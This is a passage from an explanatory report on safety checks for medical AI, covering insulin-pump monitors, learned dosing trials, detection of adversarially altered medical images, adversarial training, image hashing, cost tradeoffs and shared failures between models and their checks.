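They also object that a limiter hides whether the encoder is safe, because the pulses that reach the user always look acceptable. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by recording every correction. A limiter that acts once a month hardly affects the user, but if it acts on every sunny street, the user rarely gets the picture the encoder was trained to produce.

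### Timed rules for an insulin controller

An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a controller that calculates the insulin dose and a pump that delivers it. A fixed maximum dose is a weak safeguard, because a dose that is right when glucose is high and rising can be dangerous when it is low and falling. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAPS, an open-source controller that already has a maximum dose. When they deliberately corrupted its data in simulations, 33.9% of the runs still ended in a hazard.

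They built a monitor that checks each of the controller's commands before it reaches the pump. It uses the glucose level (BG), the insulin on board (IOB), which is an estimate of the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the direction in which each is changing. Twelve rules state which commands are unsafe in which situation. The first is

G[t₀,tₑ] ((BG > target ∧ BG′ > 0) ∧ (IOB′ < 0 ∧ IOB < β₁) ⇒ ¬decrease)

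G[t₀,tₑ] means "at every moment from the start to the end of operation", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the dash marks a rate of change. The formula means that the controller must never reduce insulin when glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is below β₁ and falling. A second type of formula requires a corrective action within a set time after the patient enters the unsafe situation.

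Clinical knowledge supplies the form of each rule, but the threshold β₁ depends on the patient. To find it, Zhou and colleagues simulated the patient with many controller faults and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. β₁ should lie just above the levels of active insulin in those runs. If it is too low, the monitor misses hazards, and if it is much too high, it raises false alarms. With r as the distance by which a hazardous run falls below the threshold, the software minimises the average of

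loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

The loss is 0.49 at r = 1 and 1.60 at r = −1, where the rule would miss the hazard. For three patients, thresholds learned from other people missed 21% to 28% of hazards, while thresholds fitted to each patient missed at most 2%.

When a command breaks a rule, the monitor replaces it until the patient is back in a safe state. If the danger is too much insulin, the substitute dose is zero. For too little insulin, the substitute in these experiments was a fixed maximum dose, which Zhou and colleagues chose so they could compare monitors fairly. A product would need a gentler substitute, because a maximum dose after a false alarm could push glucose dangerously low.

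### Results for the rule-based monitor

The tests covered 20 virtual patients in two simulators, Glucosym and UVA-Padova. Each run simulated about 12 hours without meals or exercise, as on a night after dinner. The table gives each monitor's F1 score, where 1 is best. For four of the monitors, the researchers repeated the simulations with the substitute doses switched on. The last two columns show those results.

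| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware rules, fitted to the patient | 0.97 | 0.98 | 54.0% | 8 |
| General medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 | | |
| Equations that predict the next glucose value | 0.73 | 0.96 | 4.3% | 123 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 | 40.3% | 227 |
| Simple neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 39.0% | 177 |
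| Neural network for time series | 0.88 | 0.94 | | |

The paper's abstract reports an "up to 1.4 times increase" in F1 score. This is the 141% rise from the guideline monitor's 0.41 to the context-aware monitor's 0.98 in one simulator, where the guideline monitor raised an alarm at 99% of the safe moments. The best competing monitor in that simulator scored 0.96. The context-aware monitor still raised a false alarm in 10% to 12% of the runs without a hazard.

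The monitor had an F1 score of at least 0.97 and gave about two hours' warning on average, but it prevented only 54% of the hazards. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the pump, which can add insulin but can't remove it. Once a fault has delivered too much, cutting the dose to zero may not be enough to keep glucose from falling too low. The patient could eat sugar, so for this hazard an alarm that wakes them may help more than any substitute dose. The fixed maximum dose is probably another reason, since a later system with better doses prevented many more hazards.

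### Planning a way back to safe glucose

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed substitute with a planned series of doses. Every five minutes, a neural network predicts the patient's glucose for the next half hour. If that prediction looks safe, a second network predicts the next two hours. If either prediction leaves the range from 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the time until it does so becomes the deadline.

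A search algorithm then looks for a path that brings glucose back to a target range before the deadline. The path may not fall by more than 5 mg/dL or rise by more than 3 mg/dL in any five minutes, because faster changes would be unrealistic or uncomfortable. For example, if glucose is 100 mg/dL and the deadline is 40 minutes away, the path can reach at most 124, just inside a target range of 120 to 150. A third network calculates doses that should produce the path. If the algorithm finds no path, the device warns the patient.

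The researchers tested KnowSafe on 6,545 simulated runs that had ended in a hazard without it. It prevented the hazard in 92.8% of them, compared with 50.9% for a rule-based system and 52.7% for similar networks trained without medical knowledge. Glucose fell below 70 in 44 runs and never below 54, the threshold for more severe low blood sugar. In 11,095 harmless runs, KnowSafe intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% but caused no new hazards.

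Most of the improvement seems to come from better predictions rather than path planning. A version with the same prediction networks but no path planning prevented 88.5% of the hazards. Another learned system prevented 85.4%, but it intervened in nearly all harmless runs and caused new hazards in 21.3% of them.

An older approach stops the pump whenever something seems wrong. This is sensible when the patient is getting too much insulin, but it makes things worse when the patient is getting too little, and Zhou and colleagues object that it also interrupts normal treatment. KnowSafe avoids this with a much more complicated check that uses three learned networks trained on the individual patient's data. A manufacturer would have to retrain these networks when the patient's physiology changes, and they are far harder to inspect than the twelve rules.

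The researchers tested KnowSafe's predictions on recorded glucose data from people with diabetes, where the typical error was 6 to 8 mg/dL. KnowSafe has not controlled a real patient's insulin. The recordings can't show whether its doses would have worked, because a different dose would have changed the glucose readings that followed.

### What carries over to learned perception

The controllers monitored in the two insulin studies, OpenAPS and Basal-Bolus, calculate doses with formulas that people wrote, and they failed because the researchers had corrupted their data. The success rates therefore do not show how well a monitor would catch the ordinary mistakes of a learned controller.

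The monitors use only the sensor data and the controller's command, so a manufacturer could put one after a neural network without changing the monitor or the network. The same is true of the limiter in a visual implant.

Both studies assume that the glucose readings are sound or that another system has already caught any false ones. KnowSafe's success rate fell only from 92.8% to 88.7% when attackers also altered the readings and a separate detector reconstructed the true values from earlier data. The assumption does not carry over to learned perception, which can produce a wrong reading that no detector flags. If the controller and the monitor both use that reading, both can fail at the same time.

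A system from Oregon shows how this might happen. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects when the wearer has eaten and gives insulin for the meal. It detected 83.3% of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average, but 16.6% of its detections were false. If it reported a meal that never happened while glucose was slightly above target and rising, none of the twelve rules would block the extra insulin, because they forbid an increase only when glucose is below target and falling. By the time the rules applied, the insulin would already be in the body.

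### Patient trials of learned dosing

Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested a neural network that doses insulin in patients but did not learn to do so by trial and error. According to the trial's protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the network implements an established controller that had already been through three clinical trials, so it should give nearly the same doses with less computation.

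Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a trial in which 15 adults each used the network for 18 hours and the original controller for comparison. They stayed in a supervised hotel. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original, and below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed one-sixth as much computation as the original. In UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, the centre's director, Boris Kovatchev, calls the study the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas. Participants used the network for about 270 hours in total, too short a time to reveal rare dosing errors.

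A later trial by Pryor and colleagues, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), tested a much smaller network on six adults during a week of everyday life. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the network takes up 11 kilobits of storage instead of about 3,500, small enough for a pump's limited hardware. Participants' glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time.

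In these trials, the original controller indirectly bounded the network's doses. The review reports that 99% of the small network's automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin, and that none differed when glucose was below 70. This is good evidence that the network copied the algorithm faithfully, but it does not limit future doses. If the network gave a dose every five minutes, the 1% with larger differences would come to about 20 doses per person per week. A separate limiter could cap those doses by comparing each one with the original algorithm's, but running the original on the pump would take the computation that the network was meant to save. Simple rules like the twelve above would need far less computation.

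## Detecting deliberately altered medical images

The checks described so far mostly look for unintended mistakes. An adversarial image has been deliberately changed, too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives a different answer. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a harmless mole that a network labels benign with over 99% confidence. After a tiny change to the pixels, the photograph looks the same, but the network labels it malignant with 100% confidence. Software calculated the change to mislead the network. It looks like random noise but has almost no chance of occurring by accident.

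Researchers usually measure a deliberate alteration to an image by the largest change it makes to any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An alteration of 4/255 changes no pixel's brightness by more than four steps.

The mole example comes from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The networks were right on 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of unaltered images, and on none of the altered ones. Their average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%, so a confidence threshold, which catches some ordinary mistakes, would not have caught these. Keeping the network secret helped only partly. When the researchers calculated the changes on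 a separately trained network of the same design, accuracy was 0.01% on the retinal photographs, 15.1% on the chest X-rays and 37.9% on the skin photographs.

### Who might alter an image

The most obvious motive for altering a medical image is money. An American insurer might pay for a mole's removal only if a neural network classifies a photograph of it as suspicious. A dishonest dermatologist could send a picture of another patient's mole, but an audit might reveal the substitution. A slightly altered picture of the right mole would pass that audit. The incentive exists even without AI. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

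Insurers could have the opposite motive and make mild eye disease look healthy to avoid paying for surgery. A drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment so that its drug appears to work. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues add that some people might manipulate a model to help a patient. For example, a doctor might do this when sure that a patient needs a painkiller that the insurer's software would refuse.

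In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that attacks using deliberately altered images had "yet to be found in the health care context", and no confirmed case seems to have come to light since. That is fairly weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful alteration would leave a normal-looking picture and an ordinary-looking wrong answer. The attacks that imaging departments are known to face are different. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), which describes radiology as especially vulnerable to cyberattacks, is about criminals who lock up a hospital's systems.

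Images generated entirely by AI are a related risk. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports a study in which 17 radiologists reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes unprompted. Once they knew some were fake, they told real from fake correctly 75% of the time. These fakes are meant to deceive people as well as software. A slightly altered X-ray, however, still shows a radiologist the original anatomy, so slight alterations are most dangerous where software decides alone.

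### Detectors that use the model's internal features

The case for using a detector rests largely on *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* by Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019). They used the same three tasks and kind of network as the 2018 experiment, and altered the images with four established methods. Three of the methods reduced accuracy to below 1% on every task with changes of at most 1/255.

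They then trained detectors to separate altered from unaltered images. The detectors do not examine the picture itself. They use the network's features. One detector, kernel density, measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images in the class that the network has chosen:

density = average of exp(−distance² / σ²)

The average runs over those training images, and σ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. With σ = 1 and three training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the density is 0.42. An altered image at distances of 2, 2.5 and 3 has a density of 0.007, and the detector flags it. Another detector takes the features from just before the network's final step and passes them to a set of decision trees. A third detector first rounds these features to coarse values, and a fourth compares distances to the nearest neighbours at every layer of the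 network.

The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling altered from unaltered images, from the worst to the best of the four kinds of alteration.

| Detector | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision trees on features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Rounded features | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |

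The two best detectors were almost perfect on medical images, and detectors trained on one kind of alteration also detected the others. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often scored below 0.80 against some of the same alterations.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks represent the two kinds of picture. A medical image activates a smaller and simpler part of the network's internal map than an everyday photograph does, so a small distortion is easier to see. The alteration also shifts the network's attention. In a picture of a cat, attention moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat, but in the medical images it moved from the diseased area to places unrelated to the diagnosis.

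They think medical networks are so easy to mislead mainly because developers reuse large networks built for everyday photographs on much simpler medical tasks, which makes the output change abruptly when the image changes slightly.

These results should be discounted somewhat. The skin test started with only 107 unaltered photographs. Altered images are also presumably very rare in practice. If one image in 10,000 were altered, a detector that caught every altered image and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for each altered image.

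The larger problem is that the alterations were designed to mislead the network but not to evade the detector. Detectors tested only against attackers who were unaware of them have often failed later against attackers who knew about them. Ma and colleagues expect that future alterations may stand out less. Their detectors also use features from the network under attack, so they are not independent of it.

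### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, not know the right answer. Anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to a given size can use it to build a classifier that withstands every change up to half that size, though the classifier may be too slow to run.

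In the proof, a "detector" is a model that either labels an image or rejects it. It withstands changes of up to 8 steps to an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within that limit.

Now picture every possible image as a point on a map, where the distance between two points is the size of the change that turns one image into the other. Draw a circle of radius 8 around the original. The detector never gives a wrong label inside this circle. Someone alters the image by 4 steps, which moves it halfway to the edge. The new classifier receives only the altered image and works as follows:

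1. It runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector gives a label, the label is right, because the image is inside the circle.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within 4 steps of it for an image that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the original is within 4 steps and the detector accepts it.
3. The classifier uses the label of whichever accepted image it finds. That image is at most 4 steps from the altered one, which is at most 4 steps from the original. It is therefore at most 8 steps from the original, still inside the circle, and its label is right.

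The same reasoning is familiar from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes the classifier slow. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Ma and colleagues used, contains 150,528 brightness values. If each value can rise or fall by up to 4 steps, the number of images to search has more than 140,000 digits. Shortcuts exist, but none is guaranteed to find an accepted image.

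Tramèr also proved the reverse. A classifier that withstands changes of 4 steps can become a slow detector that withstands 8, by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled one within 4 steps. Recent figures for small everyday images show what this would gain. One network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) is right on 94.2% of unaltered images, 69.4% of those altered by up to 4/255, and 48.3% at 8/255. Converted into a detector, it would withstand changes of 8/255 on 69.4% of images instead of 48.3%. But it would also reject many unaltered images, and its accuracy on those would fall from 94.2% to 69.4%. (The accuracies come from tests with known attacks, so a better attack might lower them.)

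If computing time is ignored, detecting altered images is easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in the size of the change. Buyers and reviewers can therefore test a detector's claim by halving the size of change it is said to withstand and checking whether any known classifier is as accurate against changes of that size. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best then known. One detector claimed 75% accuracy, but the best classifier reached 30% against changes half as large. Two of the 12 were the kernel-density and nearest-neighbour methods that Ma and colleagues later applied to medical images, though the claims Tramèr checked came from tests on everyday images or handwritten digits.

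The proof does not show that the 12 claims are false, because a slow classifier might in principle be far better than any that researchers can run. Tramèr doubts this, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. I find this persuasive, though it is a judgement about current methods and not part of the proof. Defences with a mathematical guarantee give it some support. One classifier withstood changes of 4/255 on 39% of images, and a separately developed detector withstood changes of 8/255 on 37%.

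The result concerns the worst alteration of a given size, so a detector can still be good at catching the alterations people actually use. Ma and colleagues report only AUROC for their medical detectors, which is not enough to apply Tramèr's test. The proof also does not cover visible patches stuck onto a picture, because patch size does not behave like a distance.

### Training the model to resist alterations

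The alternative is to make the medical model itself harder to mislead. In adversarial training, developers alter the training images as an attacker would and teach the network to give the same answer as for the originals. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, name robust training as a priority for the field.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, measured the gain and the cost on five kinds of medical image. During training, their networks minimised

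loss = error on the original image + 5 × difference between the answers to the original and the altered image

With ordinary training, changes of up to 4/255 reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all five. The table shows the results after adversarial training. The accuracy is an average over the classes, so common diagnoses do not dominate it.

| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|
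| Tissue slides | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal organs on CT | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. With ordinary training, it had been 88.6% on the tissue slides and 82.9% on the retinal scans.

Another experiment helps explain the loss. The researchers altered training images until a network gave each one a randomly chosen label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those labels. To a pathologist, these images would look like ordinary slides with random diagnoses. Yet the new network reached 59% accuracy on unaltered tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. It must have learned from patterns that predict the diagnosis but that people can't see and a tiny change can reverse. Adversarial training discourages a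 network from using these patterns, so the network also loses the accuracy they provide on unaltered images.

These figures imply that the ordinary network is right more often overall unless at least about 18% of the tissue slides, or 15% of the retinal scans, have been altered. No hospital has reason to expect rates near these. However, this calculation treats all errors alike, while a fraudster would choose the images on which a wrong answer is profitable.

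A stronger argument for adversarial training is that it also helps with images spoiled by noise, blur or poor contrast rather than by an attacker. On such images, it raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% for tissue slides and from 27.7% to 60.9% for retinal scans, and it helped on every kind of image except the chest X-rays. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on where the model will be used. They tested one type of network on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, with artificial corruption, so the exact figures may not hold for a clinical product. Adversarial training also took about ten times as much computing.

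A detector does not change the model or its ordinary accuracy, but its false alarms reduce coverage. It also gives no protection when it misses an alteration, as *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) points out. An adversarially trained model still classifies many altered images correctly even when the alteration goes unnoticed.

### Checking the file instead of the picture

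Some checks can detect an altered image without analyzing what it shows. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a scanner or camera compute a hash of each image at capture, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. The hospital stores the hash securely, and software recalculates it just before the model receives the image. If the two codes differ, the file has changed. A digital signature also detects changes but needs no central store, because the device attaches a code that only its secret key could have produced.

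This method checks the input, not the model's output, and avoids Tramèr's problem entirely. It works for changes of any size and does not need examples of earlier attacks. It would also expose an invented X-ray, which has no matching record from a scanner. The fake X-ray study proposes invisible watermarks for a similar purpose. False alarms come instead from harmless processing such as compression, which also changes the hash, so a hospital would have to hash the file again after each approved step.

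The main obstacle is that hospital software changes slowly. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a list of disease codes from 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990. Even so, Finlayson and colleagues preferred practical steps like this one to delaying the use of vulnerable models until they are robust. They thought such a delay might do more harm than good.

A hash can reveal only changes made to the file after capture. Finlayson and colleagues describe an eye doctor who attaches a misleading pattern to the camera lens, so that every photograph is already altered when the camera hashes it, and all the hashes would match. The pattern is visible, though, so someone could find it by looking at the photographs or inspecting the camera.

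## Adding a check compared with improving the model

A manufacturer can spend a limited budget on a better perception model, a validity check, or both. In the invented example used earlier, a model gets 500 of 10,000 scans wrong, and a check catches 80% of these errors but wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs. Suppose retraining halves the errors to 250, but the same check now catches only 60% of them because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

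The best option depends on how many extra readings a hospital would accept to avoid one error. The next table uses L for that number and R for the cost of retraining, converted into readings and spread over the 10,000 scans. Each option's total, in readings, is L times the number of errors that get through, plus the number of cases sent elsewhere, plus R if the model is retrained.

| | Errors that get through | Cases sent elsewhere | Cost at L = 2 | Cost at L = 5 | Cost at L = 20 |
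|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Original model with check | 100 | 1,350 | 1,550 | 1,850 | 3,350 |
| Retrained model | 250 | 0 | 500 + R | 1,250 + R | 5,000 + R |
| Retrained model with check | 100 | 1,125 | 1,325 + R | 1,625 + R | 3,125 + R |

If the check is already in place, retraining the model doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. The check misses 20% of 500 errors before retraining and 40% of 250 afterwards, which is 100 in both cases. The only gain is that 225 fewer cases are sent elsewhere, which saves about 19 hours of work at five minutes per case.

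At L = 2, the check is not worthwhile, but retraining is if R is below 500. At L = 5, retraining alone is best if R is below 600, and the check alone is best if R is higher. At L = 20, the check is worthwhile whatever R is, and retraining is also worthwhile if R is below 225. For a product that reads a million scans before its next update, the limit of 225 comes to 22,500 readings, or 1,875 hours.

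In general, a check is worth adding if L is greater than the number of cases it flags for each error it catches:

L > 1 + (1 − e)f / (ec)

where e is the model's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. The right-hand side is 3.4 for the original model and 7.5 for the retrained one. If the model's error rate fell to 1% and the check still caught 60%, it would be 17.5. An unchanged check therefore becomes a worse purchase as the model improves, although a hospital might well accept a hundred extra readings to avoid one missed brain bleed.

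### Which errors retraining removes

The share of errors the check catches drops from 80% to 60% if retraining removes only errors the check would have caught. The check caught 400 of the original 500 errors. If retraining removes 250 of those, the check catches the other 150 and still misses the same 100. If retraining instead removes the 100 missed errors and 150 others, the check catches all 250 that remain.

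Evidence from commercial software suggests that the pessimistic case is closer to the truth. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, followed services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others between 2020 and 2022. The services recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces, or positive and negative opinions in text, and each had two rivals at the same task. When a service improved, an average of 27% of its earlier errors were on cases that both rivals also got wrong, but only 10% of its corrections were. In one comparison, Amazon's service corrected 78 texts that both rivals had misjudged and began to misjudge 78 others.

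A check that could catch every error that at least one of the two rivals avoids would catch 73% of a model's 500 errors and miss 135. If the model then improved enough to halve its errors, in the proportions that Toups and colleagues found, only 25 of the 250 corrections would be among the 135 that the check misses. The check would miss 110 of the remaining 250 errors, so its catch rate would fall to 56%. This rough calculation ignores new errors, and none of the services is a medical device, but the drop is similar to the one assumed in the table.

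### How the medical cases differ

The checks described in earlier sections differ most in the information they use.

| Check | Information used | Response to a failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical rules for heart outlines | The outline and general anatomy | Corrects the outline | Stored scans |
| Threshold on a confidence score | The model's own output | Withholds or defers | Stored images from many datasets |
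| EMM for brain bleeds | The scan, read by five other networks | Shows a signal beside the answer | Stored scans, mainly from one hospital |
| CoDoC for mammograms | The model's score and clinicians' past results | Defers | Stored cases from two countries |
| RadFlag for X-ray reports | Ten more reports by the same model | Flags sentences or withholds the report | 208 stored X-rays |
| Limiter in a visual implant | The pulses and fixed limits | Corrects the pulses | Arithmetic for the limits, none for the effect on vision |
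| Monitor for an insulin pump | Glucose, active insulin and the command | Substitutes another dose | Simulated patients |

Each way of stopping bad outputs involves a tradeoff. Withholding outputs or deferring cases to readers reduces coverage and takes up readers' time, while correcting or substituting outputs can hide a failure from the user.

Improving the model also worked much better in some of these cases than in others. Training with anatomical rules left little for a check to correct on heart outlines, and a better report generator helped more than RadFlag did. The case for a check is strongest in the visual implant, because a correctly built limiter eliminates violations of the limits and no training method did.

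### When verifying is easier than solving

People often defend separate checks by arguing that verifying an answer is easier than finding it. This is true of the implant's pulses, which a limiter can test with simple arithmetic, and of impossible heart shapes. In both cases, every correct output must meet a known condition, which software can test without knowing the correct output.

Meeting the condition is only part of being correct, though, and many badly wrong heart outlines have possible shapes.

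The argument fails when a wrong diagnosis is plausible. "No bleed" is a possible answer for any head scan, so a check can't reject it by its form alone. The check has to detect blood in the scan, which is the same task the model has just attempted. Tramèr proved a similar result for deliberately altered images, which are at most modestly easier to detect than to classify if computing time doesn't matter.

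A check on a diagnosis does have one advantage over the model in that it can reject correct answers. If a hospital can read half of its scans without the software, even a crude check may be able to pick out a half that the software reads reliably. But the software then covers fewer scans, and this isn't the advantage people usually claim.

### Shared failures

A second argument for a separate stage is that it can fail on different scans from the perception model. Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of scans will both be wrong on 25 scans in 10,000 if their errors are independent, and on 500 if they always fail together.

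*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with ordinary software. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. After the programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million more and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

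Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, calculated from the published statistics.

Some of the shared failures came from difficult parts of the problem. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests.

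The published counts also show what would have happened if one program had checked another. Program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20 failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, less than one joint failure would be expected in the million tests. Comparing their outputs would have exposed program 8's errors only where the two were wrong in different ways. Program 24 never failed on the same test as program 8, so it would have exposed all 323 errors. Programs 20 and 24 both came from the other university, so a buyer could not have told from their origins which was the better check.

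Supporters of the method objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion applied to only one problem, and it was that duplicate programs may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at the extremely low failure rates such software requires. The assumption is easier to test for medical perception models because they fail much more often. A few thousand labelled scans can be enough to count the errors that a model and its check share.

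Learned models seem to share many errors. Toups and colleagues compared three services, whose error rates on one collection of texts were 7.8%, 9.5% and 12.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.09% of the texts. They were all wrong on 3.9%, about 43 times as many.

Different networks also make the same errors on medical images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on a public collection of close-up skin images. All five misclassified the same 823 images. When the researchers randomly reshuffled each network's errors among the images, the five usually had no more than three misclassified images in common.

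Cino and colleagues then showed 190 of the difficult images, and 80 that every network had classified correctly, to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience. The dermatologists correctly diagnosed 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. They recognised 53% of the difficult melanomas and 90% of the easy ones, so a clinician isn't a fully independent check either.

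Poor image quality explains some of this. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because the pictures were blurred or otherwise poor, and such images were more common among the difficult ones. An automatic blur filter could reject 83% of the poor images, but it would also discard 37% of the good ones. Retaking the poor photographs would probably help more than retraining the model or adding a check. The dermatologists also had only the image and some basic patient data, so they might have done better if they had examined the patient in person.

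Other shared errors come from the models themselves. Toups and colleagues also tested two well-known models and two dermatologists on 656 skin images. The models failed on the same images more often than chance would predict, and the dermatologists did so to an even greater extent. The models' rate of joint failure was 8.2 percentage points above chance on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below chance on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no such difference, so the difficulty of the dark-skin images alone probably doesn't explain the models' result. If the cause is a shortage of training images of dark skin, collecting more would improve both a model and a learned check.

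A model and its check can also learn the same misleading cue. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, cite a melanoma detector that reacted to surgeons' pen marks on the skin and a hip-fracture detector that relied mainly on patients' characteristics and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. A second network trained on the same images could easily learn the same cues and agree with the first model's wrong answers.

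Shared failures can change which option is better. The figures in the opening table assume that clinicians correctly read every scan the check sends them. Suppose instead that they correct only half of the errors the check catches, and misread 5% of the scans sent to them that the model had read correctly. With the original model and the check, 100 errors get through, clinicians leave 200 uncorrected, and they add about 48 new ones. That makes about 348 errors, compared with 250 from retraining alone. Doing both leaves about 224, slightly fewer than retraining alone, but requires 1,125 extra readings.

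### Failures of timing

A check can also fail by being late. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image classifier on a small computer whose general-purpose processor and graphics processor share memory. The experiment assumed a device that needs a result every 100 milliseconds. Other programs then kept the general-purpose processor busy, filled half the memory, wrote to the disk and used Bluetooth.

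| Classifier runs on | Average time, idle | Average time, busy | Slowest 1% when busy took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | 10.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| General-purpose processor | 14.5 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The classifier's answers stayed practically the same throughout, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test, although one was too slow on average. Even a light load caused some delays. With the general-purpose processor 25% busy, results took only 33.4 milliseconds on average, but at least 1% took more than 111 milliseconds.

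This result matters for devices like the visual implant, where a check has to finish before the next pulse, although the experiment did not include a validity check. A check that shares a processor with the model adds to the load and may slow both down. Ten dropout runs of 10.6 milliseconds each, done in sequence, would take 106 milliseconds and miss the 100-millisecond deadline even on the graphics processor. A larger, more accurate model could cause the same problem. The designer also has to decide what the device does when a check doesn't finish in time. If the device uses the output anyway, the check gives no protection when the device is busiest.

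Swami's two versions differed in software and numerical precision as well as hardware, and only the graphics processor's timing included preparing the image, so the figures don't show that separate hardware alone made the difference. The paper is a single-author preprint about one general-purpose image model, but it still gives a good reason to test a model and its check together under realistic load.

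### Keeping the model and the check up to date

A check can become less reliable when the model changes, even if the check stays the same. In the opening example, retraining reduced the catch rate from 80% to 60%. A manufacturer who still relied on the old figure would expect 50 errors to get through when the actual number would be 100. Confidence thresholds have this problem because a new model may give systematically higher or lower scores. Checks that use the model's internal values, such as ReXTrust, have it too.

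Fixed rules are easier to maintain because they still hold when the model is replaced. A normal left ventricle has no holes, whichever network outlines it, and a new encoder doesn't change how much charge the tissue can tolerate. The rules do need revision when the patients or the hardware change.

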